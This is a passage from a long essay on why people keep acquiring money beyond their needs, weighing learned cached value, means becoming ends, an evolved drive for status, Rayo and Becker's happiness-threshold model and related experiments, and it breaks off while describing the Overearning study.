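The table of coins leaves out future needs, which are an obvious reason to keep an eleventh coin. If the person with ten needs saves to cover 50 years of them, at one coin per active need, the average cost is 3 coins a day, or 54,750 coins in total. Good and bad days largely cancel out over that period, so a reserve of 56,000 coins would almost certainly be enough. Even if all ten needs were active every day, they would cost only 182,500 coins, so the millionth coin would still have no use.

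Many small, independent uncertainties therefore justify only a slightly larger reserve, but large dangers that affect everything at once can justify a much larger one. If money might lose 99 percent of its purchasing power, a cautious person would want 5.5 million coins to cover the same 50 years. War, confiscation or a long illness could have similar effects. But some of these dangers are poor reasons to hoard money in particular. Land or a warehouse of canned food would protect against inflation better than more coins, and health insurance costs less than saving enough to pay the largest possible bill.

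Saving by the very rich seems hard to explain this way. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that the wealthiest American households accumulate more than saving for their own or their heirs' future spending would explain. He proposed that they value wealth itself, or benefits it brings without being spent, such as power and status.

### Worth learned when coins were scarce

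Moos's 30 chips illustrate the main objection to explaining endless acquisition by learning. Temporal-difference learning assigns value to situations, and having 30 chips is a different situation from having none. A learner that tracks its holdings should discover that each additional chip improves its prospects less than the last, and so value it less. This should happen even if the chips buy many kinds of goods, because all of those needs can be met at once.

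The usual reply is that the learner may be using a cached value, a stored estimate that it does not recalculate when its circumstances change. Suppose someone has never had more than five coins, and each one has always bought 10 units of reward. That experience fits two rules equally well. Either every coin is worth 10, or the first five are worth 10 each and later ones are worth less. The difference matters if the person suddenly has a thousand coins, because someone who learned the first rule still values another coin at 10 and keeps collecting. AI researchers have observed something like this in an agent that learned to collect keys where they were scarce and over-collected them where they were plentiful.

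This reply depends on the person not finding out how little the extra money brings. Suppose someone expects a coin to bring 10, spends it and gets nothing. The learning rule from the earlier examples corrects half of each error, so the estimate falls to 5, and after five such disappointments it is about 0.3. Moos had many chances to learn this way, because he regularly spent his chips and could notice when he had eaten enough grapes. A person with $10 million has far fewer, because no purchase depends on the last $10,000 they earned, so they rarely see how little difference it made. The reply is therefore more plausible for large fortunes than for a comfortable salary.

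There is good evidence that animals sometimes act on outdated values. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then pairing the pellets with illness so that the rats came to dislike them. He next gave the rats access to the lever without any pellets. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets in training pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no reason to dislike the pellets. After long practice, the rats apparently still relied on what pressing had been worth before.

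The same effect has been harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's actions less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value. An hour or several days in a laboratory is a weak substitute for 20 years of poverty, so these failures do not settle the matter. But they are a reason not to assume that rich people who keep working are simply repeating an old habit, especially since many of them plan carefully how to make more money.

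Comparing people who grew up poor and became rich with people who were always rich could help test this explanation. If people want too much money because they learned its worth while they had little, the first group should keep pursuing money longer. But the comparison would be hard to make fair, because poor children who become rich were probably already unusually ambitious. Lottery winners would be a better group to study because they became rich by chance.

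Cached value would also explain only some rising targets. It can account for a saver who reaches $100,000 and finds that the next $20,000 seems as desirable as ever. But it predicts that the saver's interest will gradually decline as they experience having plenty, and will decline faster if they spend freely than if they leave the money in the bank.

### When the means becomes an end

An older idea, which John Stuart Mill defended in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), is that people eventually want money without expecting anything from it. Mill held that people desire only happiness for its own sake, so he had to explain why some people seem to desire virtue for its own sake too. He answered that something people first want as a means can become part of their happiness, and he gave money as an example. Apart from what they buy, coins are originally no more desirable than a heap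 of shiny pebbles. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things money buys fade.

Mill made a similar point about power and fame. He thought they gave some pleasure directly, but that their strongest natural attraction was how much they help people get whatever else they want. In his view, people associate power and fame so closely with their other wishes that they come to desire them intensely for themselves. Skinner later gave essentially the same explanation for money and approval, although he described it in terms of behavior and Mill in terms of desires.

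In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called such changes the functional autonomy of motives. Lea and Webley explain that an autonomous motive has only a historical connection to the one it grew out of, and that Allport thought the newer motive could become stronger. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another was a miser who may have learned thrift in desperate poverty and becomes more miserly with the years, long after escaping it.

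In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), as Lea and Webley summarize it, the sociologist Georg Simmel argued that people are especially likely to come to desire money for itself because it has no particular purpose of its own and they can use it in endlessly many ways. Simmel wrote that money lies at the center of a miser's life and all other goods lie at the edge, with a straight road leading from each of them to money. He warned that it would be a mistake to explain the miser's enjoyment of money by the goods it could buy.

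The difference between this idea and cached value is clearest in the learning formula, where value is a forecast of reward. If a coin has a stored value of 10 and its owner keeps it forever, no reward ever arrives. With γ at 0.9, the first error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10, or −1. If the owner lowers the value by half the error, it drops to 9.5. The value falls 5 percent at each step, so after 14 steps about half of it is gone. Misers who only forecast the rewards of spending should gradually lose interest in coins they never spend.

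Now suppose that owning the coin gives a reward of 1 at every step. The error is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the coin keeps its value of 10 for as long as the miser owns it. If each additional coin adds the same reward, the miser never has a reason to stop collecting. In the theory's terms, money would then have become an end. This would also answer the objection about holdings, because a learner could know exactly how many coins it has and still be right to want another.

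The formula has no step that turns value into reward, however often a cue comes before food. Mill, Allport and Simmel describe the change convincingly, and many people have met someone who fits the description. But none of them gives a mechanism that we could use to predict when the change should happen, or to explain why it happens to only some people.

Perhaps no such change happens, and a hoard continues to bring rewards that an observer fails to notice. The miser may feel safer each time they check the balance, or may enjoy imagining what they could buy. Simmel himself mentioned the miser's sense of power. A fortune can also bring its owner invitations, deference and admiration without being spent. If people are born with a taste for such treatment, unspent money would continue to provide a real reward.

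## Status as an evolved drive to compare

The invitations, deference and admiration that a fortune can bring are forms of status. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. People give it to those who seem able and willing to help them with their own goals. They can judge only by appearances, so a confident colleague with little skill may get it too. Because different groups need different things, the same person can have high status at work and low status at home.

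Status often goes together with power, belonging and wealth, but people can have any of these without it. Power is the ability to influence people by controlling resources or punishing them. A supervisor who got the job through a relative may have power over employees who do not respect him. Belonging means being liked and accepted, and people can be very fond of a friend without looking up to them. Wealth depends on how much money someone has, whatever others think of them. In a university research group that Shepard studied in 1954, members gave status for technical skill, regardless of income.

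Researchers also distinguish prestige, which is what Anderson and colleagues call status, from dominance, which is rank gained by frightening or coercing others. Villagers may follow a good hunter because they hope to learn from him, and a violent man because they fear him. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review because few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. They suggest that some people turn to intimidation after failing to earn respect.

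A drive for status leads people to pursue money only where money earns respect, as it often does. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged people in photographs to be more respected if their shirts carried a luxury brand. Among the Tsimane', hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on watches and radios. But tribal chiefs on the Pacific Northwest coast compete for prestige by giving their possessions away, in a ritual called potlatching. They have to collect the goods first, so the custom rewards acquiring goods but not keeping them. An evolved desire for status could therefore explain much of the striving for money in some societies but little of it in others.

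### Why selection might favor a relative measure

High-status people are healthier, live longer and have greater reproductive success, according to research cited by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021). If the same was true of our ancestors, those who wanted status would have left more descendants. This would explain why people want respect, but not why they compare themselves with others.

One possible reason is that people choose mates and allies by comparison. Suppose a hunter brings home 20 kilograms of meat a week. Most families would like him as a partner or an ally in a camp where the other hunters bring 10, but he would be nobody's first choice in a camp where they bring 40. If his brain rewarded him for reaching 20, he could relax in both camps, but if it rewarded him for doing better than the others, he would keep trying to improve in the second camp, where he needs to.

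Other people's results also show what is achievable. A forager who comes home with 30 pieces of fruit can't tell whether she chose a bad place to look or the season is bad for everyone. If her neighbors found 60 each, she probably chose badly, but if they found 15, she did well. Comparison would help her even if she never competed with them.

### Happiness as a measuring device

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, turn this second reason into a mathematical theory. They ask what kind of happiness would lead a hunter-gatherer to produce the most. In their model, the forager chooses an action x, such as which tree to climb. Her choice and luck together determine her output y, which stands for whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food or health. That output gives her happiness V(y), and she chooses the action with the highest expected happiness.

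The problem has two constraints. Happiness must lie between 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much joy or misery. The forager also cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε (epsilon), and then she picks between them at random. Stronger emotions or finer discrimination would presumably take more energy. Rayo and Becker compare the solution to an eye, which widens its pupil in the dark to make the most of its limited sensitivity.

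Suppose one tree yields 120 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 110, with each yield varying by luck with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that a forager can't feel differences in happiness smaller than ε = 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces, her expected happiness is 0.12 from the better tree and 0.11 from the worse one. She can't feel that difference, so she picks the worse tree half the time.

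A steeper scale would help, but happiness has a fixed range, so it can be steep only over a short stretch. Rayo and Becker prove that the best function puts the whole rise at a single point. Happiness is 0 below a threshold and 1 from there upward, and expected happiness is then simply the chance of reaching the threshold. It matters a great deal where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Expected happiness, better tree | Expected happiness, worse tree | Difference |
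|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pieces | 0.99997 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 120 pieces | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 200 pieces | 0.00003 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

With a low threshold, she is happy almost every time at either tree, and with a high one, she never is. She can tell the trees apart only if the threshold is close to what she can realistically achieve. As ε shrinks toward zero, the ideal threshold approaches the average output of the best available action. A forager who always makes the best choice is therefore happy only about half the time.

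The threshold has to move when conditions change. Rayo and Becker first consider a forager whose surroundings gradually drift toward plenty or scarcity. If she has been choosing well, yesterday's output is the best forecast of today's, so it becomes the threshold. After a day with 200 pieces of fruit, 150 is a disappointment, even if it would have delighted her a year earlier. If the threshold had stayed at 120 while the land became richer, every tree would pass it and she could no longer choose well between them. Because the threshold follows her output, her expected happiness is the same in every period, no matter how much she has gained.

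This may explain why some savers' targets rise each time they reach them. It depends only on the person's own past, not on their neighbors. Evolution could therefore have produced non-satiation without a drive to compare oneself with others, and the first premise of the transfer argument would need to allow for that.

In Rayo and Becker's model, happiness depends on comparison with others when some shocks affect everyone. If a drought cuts every harvest by the same amount, the neighbors' average shows how bad the drought is, and the ideal threshold for happiness becomes that average. A forager who finds 90 pieces is happy if the others average 80 and unhappy if they average 110. The same mathematics describes the best bonus for an employee whose effort the employer can't observe, because comparing employees with their colleagues removes the effect of a good or bad market. So the argument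 could apply even without genes, to anyone who sets rewards on a limited scale, perhaps including the designers of AI training.

When conditions persist and people also share shocks, the threshold combines both kinds of comparison:

threshold = own previous output + (neighbors' average now − neighbors' previous average)

Suppose a forager and her neighbors all found 100 pieces last season. This season the neighbors average 140 while she still finds 100. Her threshold is 100 + (140 − 100) = 140, so she is unhappy. If everyone finds the same amounts next season, her threshold falls to 100 + (140 − 140) = 100, and she is content again. So a neighbor who has recently become rich makes her unhappier than one who has always been rich.

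Rayo and Becker show that comparison could be useful, but this isn't evidence that it evolved for that reason. Complete habituation also fits poorly with the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners. It fits their happiness better, and happiness is what the model describes. Rayo and Becker also derive slower forms of habituation from other assumptions about how conditions persist.

Someone who feels good whenever she beats the average has a reason to spoil her neighbors' harvest as well as to improve her own. The model leaves this out because each forager in it can affect only her own output.

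### Can a comparative drive be satisfied?

Wanting to do better than others does not always mean wanting more forever. Suppose that five coworkers compare only their incomes, and that all five incomes double while prices stay the same:

| Person | Income before | Income after | Rank | Multiple of the average | Gap from the average before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $40,000 | 5th | 0.33 | −$40,000 | −$80,000 |
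| Ben | $40,000 | $80,000 | 4th | 0.67 | −$20,000 | −$40,000 |
| Chen | $60,000 | $120,000 | 3rd | 1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Dina | $80,000 | $160,000 | 2nd | 1.33 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Emil | $100,000 | $200,000 | 1st | 1.67 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

If they care only about their rank or their multiple of the average, none of them gains from the doubling. If they care about the gap in dollars, Dina and Emil gain exactly as much as Ana and Ben lose. The group as a whole doesn't gain in any of these cases, although everyone can buy twice as much.

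Whether Emil can ever have enough depends on whether he cares about his rank or the size of his lead. If he wants to rank first, he already does, and another dollar adds nothing, though anyone below him with the same desire would still want more. If he wants to be as far ahead as possible, no lead will be enough, because he can always increase it.

Even if all five want only to rank first, four of them will always be dissatisfied. Each time one moves up, another moves down and has a new reason to try harder. So the group can keep striving forever even though no member is insatiable. Emil may not be able to relax either, since Dina is close behind. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* notes that people at the top of a hierarchy also suffer from status anxiety because they fear losing their position. Like the king in Hobbes's example, Emil may need more just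 to stay where he is.

Emil can also change groups. If he moves to a head office where everyone else earns at least $300,000, he goes from first to last. Someone who joins a richer group after each success will never be at the top for long. But people often prefer not to move up like this. In experiments by Yap, Galinsky and Anderson, participants overwhelmingly chose an average organization where their profession had high status over a prestigious one where it had only moderate status. The economist Robert Frank argued that the most productive employees accept less pay than their work is worth because they enjoy their high standing. So the drive to compare sometimes leads people to turn down money.

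### Evidence that people want status

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for whether the desire for status is fundamental. Status should affect people's long-term well-being, and the desire for it should drive many kinds of behavior. The desire should also appear in all kinds of people and not be a by-product of another motive. They conclude from several hundred studies that the desire for status passes all four tests.

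Well-being rises and falls with status. In one set of studies, people whose status was one standard deviation higher had well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness changed in the same direction as their status. Tay and Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted well-being in every region, and that it predicted long-term feelings better than the other needs they measured did.

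People also react strongly to the risk of losing respect. Dickerson and Kemeny combined 208 laboratory studies of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Cortisol rose more than three times as much when others might judge the participants as when they faced stress without an audience, such as a hard test in private or bursts of loud noise. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title.

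The most important test for explaining non-satiation is whether the desire for status is a by-product of something else. Anderson and colleagues test only one such possibility, the need to belong. Every study that controlled for how accepted people felt still found an effect of status, which is good evidence that people do not want respect merely to be liked. But respect also brings influence, favors and first claim on scarce goods. Skinner counted approval among the generalized conditioned reinforcers for this kind of reason, and controlling for acceptance does not rule out his explanation. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that the rewards of status today would probably create a strong desire for it even without an evolutionary cause.

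Finding the desire for status in every society also does little to show that it is innate. If respected people are treated better everywhere, people everywhere can learn that respect is worth having. Byrnes proposes a different division, between simpler innate signals that underlie status-seeking and what people learn on top of them.

### More respect than others, or simply respect

Someone might want a great deal of respect without caring how much others get. *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) uses an experiment and a survey to separate this wish from the wish to stand above other people.

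In the experiment, 226 students in groups of five rated one another's status based on personality and skill scores that the researchers had made up. Each student then received false results on a scale from 1 to 7. The student's own rating was either 4 or 6, and the average rating of the others was also either 4 or 6. Afterward the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

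Students felt better when the others had low ratings. When everyone had the same rating, it made practically no difference whether that rating was 6 or 4. Students with a 6 felt better if they alone had it than if everyone did, although this result was borderline (p = 0.051). Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students cared only about relative status. A simpler possibility, close to Rayo and Becker's idea, is that a 6 among other 6s just looked average, because the students could only tell whether 6 was a good score by looking at the other scores.

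The survey avoids part of this problem because it explained the scale to its 715 American participants. Each chose between two groups. In the first, their own status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In the second, everyone else's averaged 4, and the participant's own status was one of seven values:

| Own status in the second group | Share who chose the second group |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
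| 4.75 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

Many participants were evidently willing to give up some respect if others lost more. Anderson and Hildreth summarize the choices with an index that is 0 for people who care only about absolute status and 1 for people who care only about relative status. The average was 0.52. If people felt the same way about income on a logarithmic scale, doubling everyone's income would still benefit each person, but only about half as much as if they ignored others (a gain of about 0.33 rather than 0.69).

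Some of the answers are hard to explain by either motive. In the top row, a quarter of participants chose to have less status than others although they could have had more without giving anything up. In the bottom row, 27 percent gave up a third of their own status even though this left them at only five sixths of the group's average, the same as before. They may have cared about the gap in points, which did shrink, or they may have misunderstood the question.

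Earlier studies suggested that people care only about absolute status. Anderson and Hildreth object that one measured the rank people felt obliged to take, and that another mixed status with things like school performance. Their own results are better evidence of a competitive desire for status, but a rating from strangers or a hypothetical number is very different from the respect of one's colleagues.

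### Whether success increases the desire

Several studies that Anderson and colleagues review suggest that people who have just received plenty of status want more of it, unlike people who have just eaten plenty of food. Blader and Chen told some participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more than others about whether their opponent showed them respect. Willer had people play a game in which they could contribute to a group fund. Players who were told that their group thought highly of them gave more in the next round, while those who were told that their standing was middling gave less.

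Neither study clearly shows that participants came to want still higher status. The negotiators may have been playing their assigned role, and Willer's participants may have wanted to repay a group that appreciated them. They may also have wanted to protect the status they had. Pettit, Yong and Spataro found that people would pay more and work harder to avoid losing status than to gain it. Army recruits with high standing also had larger stress responses than other recruits when they performed in front of an audience. Fear of losing status can keep people at the top working even if they have no desire to keep rising.

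In a newer study, Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan surveyed 528 Canadian students three times at two-week intervals, according to *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026). Students who felt they had high status, and strongly wanted it, tended to become more narcissistic in the bold, self-promoting sense. Those who were more narcissistic than usual wanted status more two weeks later. This could be a loop in which success feeds the desire for more. But the results differed somewhat between questionnaires, and the students reported their own status. Among insecure and withdrawn narcissists, the desire for status declined. At most, success seems to increase the desire for status in certain people.

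### Choosing between more money and more than others

Economists call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, even though they could buy only half as much there.

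The same people cared even more about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in vacation time. In a later study by Solnick and Hemenway, relative position mattered more for income and home size than for health and safety. Most of the goods for which relative position mattered more are easy for others to see, which suggests that people want to impress others, not just know privately that they are ahead.

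*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices that specified not only participants' own income and the average income, but also what other people believed they earned. The experiments covered 4,934 Americans and 23,334 choices, some about school grades or car safety instead of money. In the choices about income, participants would give up about 0.16 percent of what they earned to lower the average by 1 percent, a much weaker preference than the Harvard choices between imaginary worlds suggest. They would give up about 0.26 percent to make others believe that they earned 1 percent more.

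A lower average also makes any apparent income look more impressive, so the desire to look rich could explain both results. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others without their knowing it matters at most about a fifth as much as looking richer. If that is right, people mostly want others' regard and compare incomes as a way to get it. They might be born enjoying that regard, or they might have learned that people who look rich are treated better.

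These results depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When participants said what they themselves would choose, they preferred on average to look poorer than they were. The figures above come from a version in which participants earned a bonus for correctly predicting what most others would choose. Bottan and colleagues think that people hide their vanity when they answer for themselves. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that groups give less status to people who seem to want it, so people have a reason to hide that they do. But the predictions may exaggerate how much people care about status. In another study that Bottan and colleagues mention, most people thought others cared more about status than they themselves did, so the bonus may have rewarded a shared exaggeration.

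The averages also hide disagreement among participants. Some would have paid to raise other people's income, perhaps because a richer society has better schools and parks. The typical participant wanted classmates to get higher grades.

One objection is that people's actual behavior is more informative than their imaginary choices. *People barely care about relative income* points out that anyone who wants to be relatively rich can move to a poorer neighborhood or country, yet people almost never move for that reason. They move for work, family or cheaper housing, and many deliberately choose richer neighborhoods. But Bottan and colleagues cite a 2022 study of location choices by Bottan and Perez-Truglia, which found that people were more likely to relocate to areas with lower average incomes. Moving also has a drawback as a way to gain status, since it takes people away from the friends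 and colleagues whose opinion they value most. Still, the objection makes it hard to believe that half the population would really give up half its income to be ahead.

### The Easterlin paradox

If people care only about relative income, economic growth should not make a country happier. Easterlin reported in 1974 that this seemed to be true of the United States. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. This combination is called the Easterlin paradox, but it is what we would expect if only relative income matters, because doubling every income in the example of the five coworkers leaves all the ranks unchanged.

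The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the finding in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction generally rose where economies grew, although not in the United States. Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness follows income through booms and recessions, but that over ten years or longer it has not risen more in countries that grew faster. The dispute is partly about how long a period to study and which surveys are comparable.

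The trend may also look flat because income has only a small effect on happiness. Killingsworth found a five-point gap in happiness between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, a difference of roughly four doublings. Even if absolute income caused the whole gap, doubling everyone's income would raise happiness by little more than one point out of 100. A national survey with only a few answer choices could easily miss such a change, especially when marriage, health and politics are changing too.

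Even a perfectly flat trend would not prove that people compare themselves with others, because getting used to one's own income would produce the same trend. Rayo and Becker show that the two explanations cannot simply be added together. Suppose a person's reference point rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of their own past income and by 90 cents for each extra dollar their neighbors earn now. If everyone permanently earned $1,000 more, the reference point would eventually rise by $1,400, more than income did, and everyone would be less happy. To avoid this, people would also have to get used to their neighbors' success, so that each extra dollar the neighbors earned in the past lowers the reference point by at least 40 cents.

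## How to tell a learned want from an evolved one

People keep away from cliff edges because they know a fall would injure or kill them, and because they tend to feel anxious when they look straight down. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes uses this example to show that learning and an innate drive can lead to the same behavior through separate processes in the brain. By contrast, people avoid playing with loaded guns only because they have learned what guns do. Many also avoid large spiders they know are harmless, which Byrnes attributes to innate fear alone.

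If the desire for money is like the avoidance of cliffs, learning and evolution can both help explain it. It is then useful to ask how much of the desire would remain if one of them were missing.

Some wants may not fit any of Byrnes's three cases. In experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, monkeys raised in a laboratory did not fear snakes until they watched videos of other monkeys that seemed to panic at snakes. Edited videos in which monkeys seemed to panic at flowers did not make the viewers afraid of flowers. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but evolution had apparently made that fear easy to learn. People might similarly be born ready to learn that respect is worth having, without being born wanting it.

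### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley divide explanations of the desire for money into two kinds. In Tool Theory, people want money only to the extent that they can exchange it for other things, so wanting money needs no more psychological explanation than wanting a screwdriver. In Drug Theory, money also acts directly on a motive that evolved for something else, as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar. Money would have to do this through thought rather than the senses, but a novel does the same when it makes readers cry over fictional characters.

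Drug Theory explains little unless it specifies which motive money acts on. Lea and Webley suggest two, the enjoyment of trading and the enjoyment of playing with small objects. Trade with strangers gave early humans a wider network of people to rely on, so natural selection may have made trading pleasant in itself. Lea and Webley admit this is the most speculative part of their theory.

Their case against a pure Tool Theory rests on a collection of anomalies:

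- British people remembered coins from before the 1971 currency reform as larger than the identical coins under their new names, which a decade of inflation had devalued.
- People respond partly to the number on a paycheck, not just to what it buys. If pay rises 5 percent while prices rise 8 percent, a worker can buy about 3 percent less but may still feel better off.
- Young British adults thought it wrong to give their mothers money as a present, although cash would let a mother choose what she wanted. A book token of the same value was much more acceptable.
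- In a brain-imaging study, an immediate payment activated areas associated with immediate reward, although it came as tokens for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive.
- Some people hoard money that they have no plan to use.

Most of these findings concern how people perceive and handle money, and would also hold for someone who wanted very little of it. A son who won't give his mother cash may worry that it looks thoughtless. Only the hoarding bears directly on non-satiation. In a commentary published with the article, Don Ross and David Spurrett object that true misers are very rare and that Lea and Webley give no figures for how common they are.

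Ross and Spurrett also object that, by these definitions, almost anything people want is both a tool and a drug. People eat for nutrition and for pleasure, and even a drink in a bar can be the first step toward having children. Lea and Webley reply that the two theories are broad classes, meant to direct attention to the older motives behind the desire for money.

Another commentator, Adrian Furnham, doubted that money is such a powerful motive, at least at work. In response, Lea and Webley cite a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They managed about 45 seconds on their own and 75 with strong urging or hypnosis. When the experimenter offered them a $5 bill to beat their record, they averaged 110 seconds. This is good evidence that money motivates people, but it doesn't show that they always want more.

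### Why a "drug" can be learned

A want for money can be learned even when money acts as a drug rather than a tool. Lea and Webley class Skinner's account as a pure drug theory, although it is entirely about learning. They do so because money, in this account, gains its power merely by accompanying other rewards, whether or not anyone understands what it can buy. They also class Allport's account as a drug theory.

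Tool and drug differ in whether a want depends on what money can do for its owner now. Learned and evolved wants differ in where they come from. All four combinations are possible:

| | Mainly learned | Mainly innate |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on what money can do now | A couple saves for a house because they have learned what houses cost | A man buys a watch because he enjoys admiration |
| Does not depend on it | A rich woman still values each coin as she did when she was poor | A miser's coins satisfy an inborn urge to collect |

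Evidence that money acts like a drug therefore does not show that evolution is responsible. The rich woman in the table has a cached value, which an observer could easily mistake for an instinct.

Three of the commentaries argued that conditioning can explain the desire for money without the idea that money acts like a drug. In reply, Lea and Webley pointed out that in 2006 there was little evidence that animals could even connect one token with several rewards. Later experiments with pigeons have partly answered this objection, but they did not test whether such a token still appeals to an animal that needs nothing.

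### Mixed accounts of money

Byrnes's account of status combines learning with innate drives. People generally like to lead, by which he means getting their way with others, and one obvious reason is that leading gets them what they want. But Byrnes strongly believes that innate drives contribute too. He doubts that the genome could specify anything as abstract as a drive to lead or to imitate successful people. Instead, he proposes a drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, both stronger in some people than in others. Each person then learns what satisfies these drives in their society, which might be owning a sports car or being modest, depending on the town.

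This kind of account could explain why people still want money when they aren't hungry. Suppose that spending a coin on food gives a hungry person a reward of 10 and a full person none, while spending it on something that friends admire always gives a reward of 4. With γ at 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a coin about to buy food is worth 9 to a hungry person and nothing to a full one, while a coin about to buy admiration is worth 3.6 to both. The coin's value is learned in either case, but it remains after a meal only because the innate reward for admiration doesn't depend on hunger. Whether a person can ever have enough money then depends on whether their desire for admiration can be satisfied.

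A drive to feel feared could work in the same way in an employer who enjoys being able to fire people. The studies that treat status as freely given respect would miss this motive because they leave out dominance.

Byrnes goes further and claims that people are rewarded for saving before they buy anything. He thinks that someone putting money aside for a car they will buy in three months usually enjoys saving, rather than suffering now for a benefit later, because they feel proud and tell their friends about the plan, or at least imagine telling them. He gives a similar explanation for an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later.

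Byrnes thinks something must reward the student sooner because distant rewards are discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.999 per day, a reward three months away still counts for 91 percent of its full value, but one 15 years away counts for only 0.4 percent. The student has also never been a doctor, so no past reward could have taught them what being one is worth. A reward for imagined approval arrives on the day they sign up for the class. Byrnes may underestimate planning, since people can reason about a distant outcome without discounting it so mechanically.

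If this is right, a miser can keep enjoying money without spending any. Each deposit brings a little pride, just as the coin in the earlier example gave its owner a reward of 1 at every step. But the pride depends on what the miser thinks other people admire. A saver might continue indefinitely if his friends admire thrift, but should lose interest if they find hoarding ridiculous. The claim is hard to test because the approval can be imaginary, so even finding someone who saves in complete secrecy would not refute it.

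An evolved tendency to hoard would not depend on approval. In two other commentaries on Lea and Webley, David Booth and Paul Bouissac point out that many animals store far more food than they need at the time. Laboratory rats also hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac adds that damage to one part of the frontal lobe can make people collect things compulsively, which suggests that the healthy brain restrains an urge to collect. Lea and Webley answer that most people do not hoard money and save less than they intend to. This is a strong objection to hoarding as a general explanation, but weak restraint might still explain a few misers.

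Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe propose a broader evolved tendency. They think natural selection favored reward systems that stay active after an immediate need is met, because food and opportunities to trade were scarce for most of human history. Like Rayo and Becker's moving threshold, this would make people keep wanting more even without comparing themselves with others. The idea fits overeating, but people do get full, so past scarcity alone cannot make a desire endless.

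Behavior learned through fear can also be very persistent. Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace describe dogs that learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping long after the experimenters turned off the shocks. A dog that always jumps never finds out that it could safely stay where it is. Someone who works constantly for fear of poverty may be in the same position, because they never stop long enough to discover that they would be fine. This explanation requires only an ordinary dislike of hardship, not rivals or an evolved taste for wealth. If it is right, an illness or a forced retirement should end some people's desire to earn more.

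### Is status-seeking itself learned?

The mixed accounts assume that people are born enjoying admiration. Everyone may instead learn to want it because of the benefits it brings. Babies depend on other people's attention from birth, so they could learn this very early. Status-seeking in young children would then look innate even though it was learned.

Russell Belk, another commentator on Lea and Webley, thinks that people learn to want money as they learn manners, and that prestige and power are among the reasons they want it. Lea and Webley joke in reply that if this were true, people would either care much less about money or have much better manners. They have a point, because parents and teachers spend years teaching manners with mixed results, while hardly anyone has to be taught to want admiration. But we would expect people to learn to want admiration faster than they learn manners,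 because admiration benefits the person who receives it and manners mostly benefit others.

The pleasure we get from a stranger's compliment on a train seems to be better evidence for an innate drive. It can last for the rest of the day, although we will never see the stranger again and can gain nothing from their good opinion. But most compliments come from people we meet again, and a cached value learned from those could easily carry over to strangers.

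### What each explanation predicts

The mixed accounts make a clean separation unlikely, but the two pure explanations still differ in what they predict:

| Situation | If people want money through learned value | If they want it through a comparative drive |
|---|---|---|
| There is nobody to compare with | They may still accumulate too much | They take only what they can use |
| They are hungry | Money appeals more, unless its appeal has become independent of any one need | Hunger makes little difference |
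| Money stops buying things | It loses its appeal as people discover this | It loses its appeal when it stops impressing others |
| Nobody can store much wealth | Few people strive for possessions | People compete for rank in other ways |
| People grow up in different cultures | Their desires differ with what their society rewards | Some people in every society want to stand above others |

#### Earning chocolates alone

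*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments that removed most of the ordinary reasons to earn more. According to the procedure quoted in Bownds (2013), each participant sat alone at a computer. For five minutes, they could relax to music or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise, which represented work. Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others for every 120. They could eat their chocolates during the next five minutes, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

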